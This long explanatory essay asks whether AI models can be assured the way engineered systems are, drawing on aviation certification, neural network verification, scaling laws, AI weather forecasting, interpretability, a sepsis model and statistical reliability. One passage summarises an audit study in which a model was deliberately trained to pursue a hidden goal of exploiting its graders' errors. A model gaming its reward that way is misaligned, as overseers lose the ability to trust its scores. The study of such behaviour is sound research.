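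A language model at temperature zero is somewhat like a hash function. Running it on a prompt shows what it does with that prompt, and if the arithmetic is also repeatable, the output will stay the same as long as the model and set-up do. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, so predicting the model's behaviour requires some reason to generalise from tested prompts to untested ones. Models are far more predictable than SHA-256, and most rewordings of a question don't change the answer. The difficulty is the exceptions, such as images that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small to see.

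Removing randomness can hide a problem. Suppose an agent gives "delete the files" a probability of 49 percent and "keep the files" 51 percent. At temperature zero it keeps them every time, so a tester could repeat the run a thousand times without seeing a deletion. For a real user, a slight rewording of the request might be enough to make the agent delete the files. With random sampling, the tester would see a deletion within a few runs.

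Repeatability is still useful. After an accident, investigators could replay exactly what the model did, then change one thing and replay it again. Repeatability also helps developers train models. In one common kind of training, one program collects a model's answers and another adjusts the model's parameters according to how good the answers were. Thinking Machines Lab found that when the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities, the model's performance collapsed partway through training unless the developers added a correction. When the calculations matched to the last bit, training went smoothly without the correction.

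### What aviation means by deterministic

People in aviation often say that certified software must be deterministic, and they mean more than that it gives the same output for the same input. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers must show that the software finishes in time even in the worst case, does not run out of memory and handles arithmetic safely. They must also trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

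An ordinary neural network with fixed parameters has more predictable timing than much conventional software, because it performs the same number of multiplications for every input. But it fails on tracing, because no one can identify the parameters that implement a given requirement, and there are usually only training examples to trace from, not a written specification. The test of conditions also means little for a program that consists of a few loops over a huge table of numbers.

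Regulators have responded by asking for other evidence. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for what it calls learning assurance, which includes showing that the data cover the conditions of use and analysing how stable the training and the finished model are. The guidance covers models that finish learning before they enter service and that assist people or work alongside them. The agency published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026.

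The US Federal Aviation Administration has moved more slowly. In its 2024 roadmap, it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and proposes to start with low-risk uses. The roadmap is not a rule, and in 2025 American applicants still had to work out the requirements with the agency project by project. Both agencies treat fixed models as the easier case, but neither considers a model acceptable just because it is fixed.

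### Proving what a network will do

Researchers got much further with one small group of networks, developed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system's designers had calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for many aircraft computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained networks that imitated an early version of the table and took up about a thousandth of the space.

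The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 units and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scored five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the lowest score won. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. One statement was that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". If X is the set of all such situations and f_a(x) is the score of advice a in situation x, this means

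for every x in X: f_clear(x) > min f_a(x), taken over the four turns a

Testing cannot establish this, because X contains infinitely many situations. Reluplex looks for a counterexample instead. Each unit in these networks outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off (giving 0) or on (giving s). Fixing which units are on turns the whole network into a set of linear equations, and a computer can then quickly check whether any situation in X violates the statement. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to fix 300 units, about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try. Reluplex therefore leaves most units undecided, splits a case in two only when it has to, and rules out enormous numbers of combinations at once. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the statement holds for every situation in X. The team proved many of the statements they tried, found counterexamples to others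 and sometimes ran out of time.

The proofs make the prototype about as predictable as a machine can be, but only in the respects that somebody specified. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined what happens when an aircraft follows the prototype's advice from one moment to the next, and found collisions even with perfect sensors and another aircraft flying in a straight line. The proofs were sound, but they covered only single pieces of advice, and nobody had proved that the aircraft would miss each other. Rounding can also cause failures, because proofs of this kind often assume exact arithmetic. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to make image classifiers fail on inputs that a verifier had declared safe.

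A language model can have fixed parameters and repeatable arithmetic, which is one of the features that made ACAS Xu provable. It lacks the others, because its inputs are long texts rather than five numbers with known limits, and it is enormously larger. Mohseni and colleagues note that checking a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of cases in the worst case. According to the National Academies, formal methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

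The missing specification may be the hardest of these to supply. ACAS Xu had a table of the correct advice. The National Academies ask how anyone would write a formula over pixels for whether a picture contains a car. "Gives no dangerous medical advice" is harder still to specify, because doctors would disagree about some cases, and a faster computer would not resolve their disagreement.

Not all machine learning faces these obstacles. Mohseni and colleagues say that shallow models that use a few sensor readings avoid the difficulties that images cause, and they suggest dividing a large learned component into smaller ones with narrower tasks. A language model's developers can apply part of this idea by putting a small, checkable program between the model and anything it could damage.

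### What evidence would settle it

A perfectly repeatable model can still surprise its developers, so more work on rounding will not end the argument. A better experiment would be to freeze a model, make it repeatable, and have its developers predict how it will behave on whole classes of untried input, chosen by outsiders, and state how sure they are. If the forecasts were consistently right, including those of rare and harmful failures, most of the critics' case would be answered. If the developers were often confident and wrong, the model would not be comparable to certified flight software, however repeatable it was.

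The experiment should also cover retraining, because a forecast that holds for only one seed may be right by luck. Developers cannot afford to train their largest models from scratch many times. But they could repeat the last and cheapest stage with ten seeds, as D'Amour's team did with the retinal models, and publish how much the ten models' stress test results differ.

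## Explanation by mechanism

To predict how a frozen model will behave on untried inputs, developers would want to know how it works inside. Critics of engineering comparisons often say that engineers have this kind of knowledge and developers do not. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues, 2026) holds that mathematical models can describe causes completely in physics and engineering, whereas biologists study open systems whose causes run across many scales. Much of engineering doesn't fit this description, because engineers have often designed things successfully by measuring what worked, without an adequate theory of why it worked.

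### What a mechanism gives a designer

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), the account of mechanism that philosophers cite most, defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. A complete description has no missing steps, so someone who knows that A leads to B, but not what A does to bring B about, has only part of the explanation.

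Machamer and colleagues wrote about neurobiology and molecular biology, and they don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. But their account suits machines well. In a simple safety valve on a boiler, a spring presses a plug into a hole with force F while the steam pushes the other way on the plug's area a. The valve opens when the pressure reaches

p = F/a

With this knowledge, a designer can predict the pressure at which a valve with a stiffer spring will open, even if nobody has built one. The formula also predicts that doubling the plug's area will halve the opening pressure. If a boiler bursts despite its valve, the investigator knows to check for a stuck plug, a spring that is too stiff or a hole too small to let the steam out fast enough. The formula leaves out the size of the hole, but anyone who knows how the valve works can see that it matters.

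Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that this school of philosophy never specifies which parts, at which level of detail, belong in a good explanation. The choice is obvious for a valve but difficult for a neural network, because the network's parts could be single parameters, single units or patterns spread over thousands of units.

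### Forty-eight propellers

In 1916 aircraft designers had a theory of propellers that treated each slice of a blade as a small wing, but it was not accurate enough for choosing a propeller. William Durand and E. P. Lesley of Stanford University therefore tested 48 model propellers in a wind tunnel for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor. The models covered every combination of three pitch ratios (the distance a propeller would screw itself forward in one turn, divided by its diameter) and two versions each of four other features, such as the width and outline of the blades.

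Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, studied these tests in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. In the method he calls parameter variation, engineers change the features of a device one by one, measure its performance each time and use the results to design new devices. In his view, they do this to get on with the job when no useful theory exists. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* describes a similar lesson he drew from the Britannia Bridge, a railway bridge of huge iron tubes that opened in Wales in 1850. Its builders learned how to stop thin iron plates from buckling mostly by loading model tubes until they failed. Vincenti called what they learned engineering knowledge, and thought it quite different from a scientific theory.

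Durand and Lesley were not working blind, however. A propeller's efficiency is the useful power it delivers (thrust times forward speed) divided by the power it takes from the engine. For a given shape, as long as the stickiness and compression of the air matter little, this depends only on

J = V/(nd)

where V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and d the diameter. A propeller 2.7 metres across that turns 25 times a second at 40.5 metres per second has J = 0.6. So does a 0.9-metre model that turns at the same rate in a wind of 13.5 metres per second. This law allowed designers to apply measurements on a small model to a large propeller. It is a piece of theory, though it doesn't say why one blade is better than another.

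The condition about the air was the weak point, so Durand and Lesley kept checking. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* reports tests of 16 more shapes, and *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926) compares measurements from real flights with wind tunnel tests of similar models. The tip of the large propeller above moves at about 210 metres per second, and the model's tip at only about 70. As engines grew more powerful, blade tips approached the speed of sound, where propellers lose efficiency, and low-speed tests could not measure the loss.

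Engineers can work without a full explanation of the mechanism inside the range they have tested, and beyond it if they know what has to stay the same. They also test theories. Vincenti's talk *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) describes engineers who ran experiments to find out how useful a theory would be to a designer, which is a different question from whether it is true.

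### Scaling laws

Developers of language models vary parameters too. They train many small models, measure the loss of each and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to decide how to build a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss in predicting the next token of a text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The researchers estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and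 β as 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18 percent.

DeepMind used a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and amount of training data to improve on the design of its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, its limited size added only 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data added 0.25. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most of the tests the team tried.

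This is good engineering of the kind Durand and Lesley did, but it has less theory behind it. Nobody has derived α and β from an accepted account of how networks learn, so developers can't say in advance which changes would bend the curve. The estimates are also uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues read the original data off a published graph, fitted the formula again and got a β of 0.37. Two such curves can agree over the range of the data and diverge far beyond it.

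Another difference is that Durand and Lesley measured thrust and power, which designers wanted to know, whereas a scaling law predicts the loss, and few people want a model for its loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill such as long multiplication affects so few tokens that a model could gain or lose it with hardly any change in that average. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and also forecast its success on a set of programming problems (OpenAI, 2023). But on a task that asks whether a bet was wise whatever its outcome, larger models had been doing worse and worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined published data and found predictable trends in scores on particular tasks only 39 percent of the time.

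### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasters have models with and without a mechanism, so comparing the two can show what is lost when the mechanism is missing. Conventional models use the equations of physics to calculate how the air will move, with approximations for anything too small to simulate, such as single clouds. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere since 1940 that combines observations with a physics-based model.

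Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). They chose FourCastNet, an early model that can be trained repeatedly without much compute, and prepared five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. On each version they trained five copies of the model from different random starting values. They then tested all 25 models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

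| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, but no strong tropical storms | About as good as Full |
| No strong storms | Every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 to 5 | Far too weak |
| No Western Pacific | Only the strong storms in that ocean basin | Between the two, for storms in that basin |
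| No North Atlantic | Only the strong storms in that ocean basin | Between the two, for storms in that basin |

The random version was a control. It lost as much data as the version without strong storms but still forecast well, so the amount of data did not cause the failure.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is an example of this failure. Its winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre, and in this data Category 5 begins below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure never falling below 980. Anyone relying on them would have prepared for a moderate storm. These models were about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong ones, so the usual scores did not reveal the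 problem.

The models' training data already included similarly low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics reach them too. But those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Training on strong winter storms did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones, but training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did. The models trained without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and they matched the models trained on the full data for 3 of them.

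The fully trained models forecast the strengthening correctly but got part of the cyclone's mechanism wrong. Sun and colleagues checked a balance of forces that nearly holds in real cyclones, in which the pull of low pressure towards the centre matches the tendency of the circling air to fly outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the fully trained models' forecasts broke this balance about as badly as those of the models that had not been trained on any strong storms.

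Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a similar pattern in rain. In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers suspected that the models had learned from equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere. They trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no such storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours. Its Dubai forecast fell to just over 30, although it still predicted the winds and pressures well.

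This shows that GraphCast uses what it learned in other places. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data trained the model to predict that rain from such storms stops at 30 millimetres, rather than simply leaving out heavy rain. The cyclone experiment is a better test of extrapolation because it removed samples and trained the model from scratch.

Other results from 2026 seem at first to refute it. Zhang and colleagues had reported that three learned models underestimated record heat, cold and wind more than a physics-based forecast did. Those models give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the best such forecast is 39, which misses a record of 40 even though the model may have had all the relevant information. Newer models give a range of forecasts.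 *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with Europe's leading physics-based system on the record heat of 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than all of the physical system's forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the learned model WeatherNext 2. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the learned models' advantage on heat grew as temperatures went further past the old record, but their advantage on wind shrank as wind speeds did the same.

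How good a model looks also depends on the scoring. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to whether a score penalizes missed events or false alarms more heavily. Still, these studies show that having the right equations doesn't guarantee the best forecast. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of heat records that the physical system missed to 9 to 16 percent, so some of its misses came from a bias that its equations had not prevented.

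A local record is a much easier test than the one FourCastNet failed, so these results do not show that learned models can do without examples. A temperature that is new for one town in March may be common elsewhere, or in the same town in July. Forecasts of cyclones also suggest that learned models need examples. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google DeepMind's model FGN predicted positions better than the physical system for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but still made the strongest winds too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a special database of cyclones and forecasts their strength better than specialised physical models do. Its developers made up for the weakness with more data about cyclones, as the FourCastNet result would suggest, and did not need to program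 in the physics.

### Inside the network

Programmers know the equations in a conventional weather program because they wrote them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover something equivalent from a network after training. Their most complete results come from very small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) studies a network that receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours.

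The network had found a method that none of the researchers had given it. It first turns each number into a position on a circle, described by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. Next it combines the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, in effect using the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score that depends on

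cos(w(a + b − c))

The score for c is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. A wrong answer can come close to the maximum for one value of w, so the network adds up the scores for five values, and only the right answer scores high on all five. To test this account, the researchers deleted the parts of the output that used these five values, and the network failed. When they deleted everything else instead, it performed slightly better than before.

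That explanation would satisfy Machamer and colleagues, since it identifies the parts and what each does, leaves no large gap and predicts the effect of a change. It covers nearly everything the network does, but it may not apply to another network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a slightly different design can solve the same problem by another method, so a developer who retrains a model may have to explain it again.

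Large language models are much harder to explain this way, partly for the reason Franklin-Hall gives. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for "features", patterns over many units that stand for one thing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento". So the model was using the intermediate step, and had not just memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

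The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. They also traced many of the steps in a simplified substitute for the model, which may not work quite the same way. Each explanation is also about only one prompt, so knowing how the model found Austin doesn't tell anyone what it will do when a user asks for medical advice.

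Researchers disagree about whether they will ever explain a whole large model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a system this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from full reverse engineering, towards partial methods that it judges by their usefulness on practical tasks. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had led the work on the 113-hour clock. In the same month Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full explanation. He and his colleagues train networks in which nearly all the parameters are zero. These networks have much simpler mechanisms but need far more computation to reach the same ability as ordinary ones.

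The DeepMind team's choice is sensible for a designer's purposes. Engineers rarely have a complete explanation either, and a partial one is enough to locate or correct a known fault, but not to rule out unknown ones. A researcher who understands a quarter of a model's answers can show that the model contains something dangerous, but finding nothing wouldn't rule out danger, which may be in the rest. Ruling it out through interpretability requires either a nearly complete explanation or a model built so that the unexplained part can do little harm.

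### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people expect too much of explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors rightly prescribe many treatments without knowing how they work, as they did with aspirin for decades. Psychiatrists still don't know how lithium prevents episodes of mania, but they are justified in prescribing it because trials show that patients do better on it. London also warns that accounts of mechanism in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who prefers an explainable method to a more accurate one may be harming patients for an explanation that may itself be wrong. He concludes that checking a system's accuracy matters more than explaining its output.

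A treatment can do harm even when its mechanism seems clear. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. In machine learning, the accepted explanation of batch normalisation also failed, although the technique itself still worked.

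A trial supports a treatment only for patients like those who took part. In 1999 a trial found that spironolactone, an old drug, cut deaths from severe heart failure by 30 percent. Doctors in Ontario began to prescribe it much more widely, and hospital admissions for dangerously high potassium rose severalfold among older heart patients. The trial had excluded people with badly damaged kidneys and had checked participants' potassium regularly. Doctors knew that the drug makes the kidneys hold on to potassium, so in this case they could have used the mechanism to work out which new patients were at risk. They could not have done so from the trial's results alone, which did not show which differences between patients mattered.

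London largely accepts this limit. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which somebody has checked its accuracy. That works for a program that looks for one disease in one type of scan, as long as hospitals notice any distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use). It works less well for a general-purpose language model, which people use for tasks that nobody has listed or tested. The weather models show that even a narrow task can include cases that a trial misses. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms would have passed a trial on ordinary weather, but that trial would not have tested it on a Category 5 hurricane.

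So London is right that not knowing a system's mechanism is no reason to reject it if it has passed a good trial, as long as people use it only on cases like those in the trial.

### A contest between two teams

If mechanistic explanations matter in practice, people who have them should make better predictions than people who don't. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came close to testing this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic graders used in its training by exploiting their known errors. Then they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. But the training data may have helped the three teams more than the parameters did, so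 the result isn't clear evidence that interpretability helped.

A better contest would borrow the design of the storm experiment. Researchers would train several language models and leave one class of difficult cases out of the training data of some of them, without saying which. Two teams would get the same test results and the same description of the data, but only one would also get the parameters and interpretability tools. Both teams would then predict how well each model will do on the missing cases and say how sure they are. If the team with the tools did clearly better, developers without mechanistic explanations would be missing something that engineers use. If the teams did equally well on model after model, the tools would add little to what developers can learn from behaviour. Developers would then be in roughly the same position as Durand and Lesley in 1917, who had useful measurements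 but no good reason to trust them outside the range they had tested. The researchers would have to repeat the contest on larger models, since a tool that explains how a model does addition on a clock may be of no use on a model that writes software.

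## Statistical assumptions and engineering uncertainty

Developers can count a model's mistakes even if they cannot explain how it works, and statisticians can estimate how much chance may have affected the count. Structural engineers use statistics too, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody knows how strong next winter's worst gale will be. Engineers also make many assumptions, and some of the probabilities they publish are less reliable than they appear. This weakens a common objection to engineering comparisons, which is that engineers know their odds while developers only assume theirs.

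### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 test examples wrong, an observed error of 2 percent. Its true error could be higher, if the test set happened to contain easy examples. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how much higher. If r is the true error, r̂ the observed error and n the number of examples, then for any ε above zero

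P(r − r̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side equals 5 percent when ε = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is about 0.012. The developers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true error is at most 3.2 percent. If many teams drew their own test sets and did this calculation, at least 95 percent of them would get a limit at or above the true error. An exact calculation gives a tighter limit, just under 2.3 percent. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, so it is as good for a network with a billion parameters as for a simple rule.

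It does depend on the condition Varshney noted for training, that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, and either part of it can be false.

Suppose 5 percent of the cases the model meets in use belong to a group that was absent from the test set, and it gets half of these wrong. If its error on the familiar cases really is 2 percent, its error in use is

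0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%

This is well above the limit of 3.2 percent, even though the calculation was correct. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for random variation between test sets drawn from the same population, but not for a change of population. Testing on a million examples from the old population, with the same error rate, would lower the limit to 2.1 percent and make the developers more confident in a false conclusion.

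Independence fails if, say, the 10,000 examples are scans of only 100 patients, and the model gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The developers then have only 100 independent results, and the limit rises to about 14 percent.

Developers can correct for some kinds of distribution shift. If a hospital has more elderly patients than the test set did, they can give the elderly examples more weight. But as Varshney and Alemzadeh point out, such corrections are impossible when nobody can know which distribution the examples came from. Developers also can't reweight a group that has no members in the test set, but even a rough idea of the group's size would help. If at most 5 percent of cases are unfamiliar and the model gets every one of them wrong, its error is still no more than about 8 percent, as long as the 3.2 percent limit holds for the rest. Developers would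 need a source other than the test set for the 5 percent figure, such as a count of the hospital's patients.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to catch early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of American hospitals, sold hospitals a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

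The usual measure for such a model is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalised patients but still missed 67 percent of those with sepsis, and about one alert in eight was correct.

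Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. It would, but it would also make the alarm miss even more cases. The threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

The model was less accurate at Michigan, which was not one of the three health systems that supplied Epic's data. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, attributed the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis and dated its onset, rather than to the new population. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan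 team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores from after the clinician had stepped in. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it measured how well the model agreed with doctors who already suspected sepsis, while hospitals were buying the model to find cases that doctors had missed.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) compared results for the same model at the same hospital, changing only which scores counted. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only those from before any sign of treatment. The model could use a doctor's orders as evidence, so part of its apparent skill came from the doctor's judgment. The i.i.d. assumption covers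 the labels as well as the patients, and a test can break it by measuring performance on a slightly different task from the one that users care about.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. It performed better than the old version at all four. Yet the score at which it caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's alert threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alerts. Staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. By Epic's count, 95 organisations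 were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. When the researchers counted one score per patient, the model did as well as Epic had said. When they counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for each true one. They then simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as busy hospitals do, and the AUC fell almost to the level of guessing because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

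| Version | Who measured it | What they counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Its own definition of sepsis | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2021 | Highest score before sepsis | 0.63 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2024 | Highest score before any treatment | 0.47 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2026 | Highest score before sepsis | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites of its own | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2026 | Highest score before sepsis, after local adjustment | 0.82–0.92 |
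| 2 | Boston area, 2026 | One score per patient, no adjustment | 0.86 |
| 2 | Boston area, 2026 | Every score, no adjustment | 0.62 |

Sampling error explains almost none of this spread, because most of these teams had tens of thousands of patients and could estimate their AUC to within a point or two. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models also did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that their performance varied widely from place to place.

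### The reliability index

Structural engineers calculate something that looks much more secure. Let R be the strength of a steel part and S the largest load it will meet, both in the same unit. The part fails if S exceeds R. Both vary, so engineers describe each by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and combine them in the reliability index:

β = (μR − μS)/√(σR² + σS²)

The index β is the average surplus of strength over load, divided by the standard deviation of that surplus. Suppose strength and load are independent, with means of 390 and 200 and standard deviations of 40 and 30. The surplus then averages 190 with a standard deviation of 50, so β is 3.8. If strength and load are also normally distributed, the part has about 7 chances in 100,000 of failing. According to *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014), the main European standard sets a usual target of 3.8 for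 a working life of 50 years and raises it to 4.3 where a failure would have grave consequences.

Doubling both standard deviations halves β to 1.9 and raises the chance of failure by a factor of about 400, to about 3 in 100. The average strength is still almost twice the average load, so a safety factor, the older way of allowing for uncertainty, can stay the same even when the risk changes greatly.

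The calculation also depends on the shape of the distributions, especially in their tails. Suppose the load has the same mean and standard deviation as before but follows a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use to model each year's strongest wind. Its longer upper tail raises the chance of failure tenfold, to about 7 in 10,000, although β hasn't changed.

The normal and Gumbel curves differ most for extreme loads, which are the ones that matter, but these are so rare that an engineer would struggle to use them to choose between the curves. A load above 320 has a chance of about 1 in 30,000 each year on the normal curve and 1 in 300 on the Gumbel curve. Even if the Gumbel curve is right, a 50-year record has an 85 percent chance of containing no such load. The engineer can check the middle of the curve, where there is plenty of data, but has to assume that the tail continues in the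 same way. The same problem arises with strength. On the normal curve, about one part in 850 has a strength below 268, so a laboratory that breaks 100 samples will probably find none that weak.

Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, lists target failure probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million a year, depending on how serious a failure would be and how much warning the structure would give, and says that they are "operational or notional probabilities and not … relative frequencies". They don't predict how often structures actually collapse, because most real collapses have causes that the calculation leaves out, such as a misread drawing, an overlooked layer of soft ground or an order for the wrong steel. In one of his examples the reliability index β is 3.02, a failure chance of about 1 in 800. If the builder uses a weaker grade of steel by mistake, β drops to 1.00 and the chance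 becomes about 1 in 6. The mistake replaces the expected distribution of strengths with another one, rather than producing an unlucky draw from it, just as a new group of patients changes the distribution of the data a hospital's model receives.

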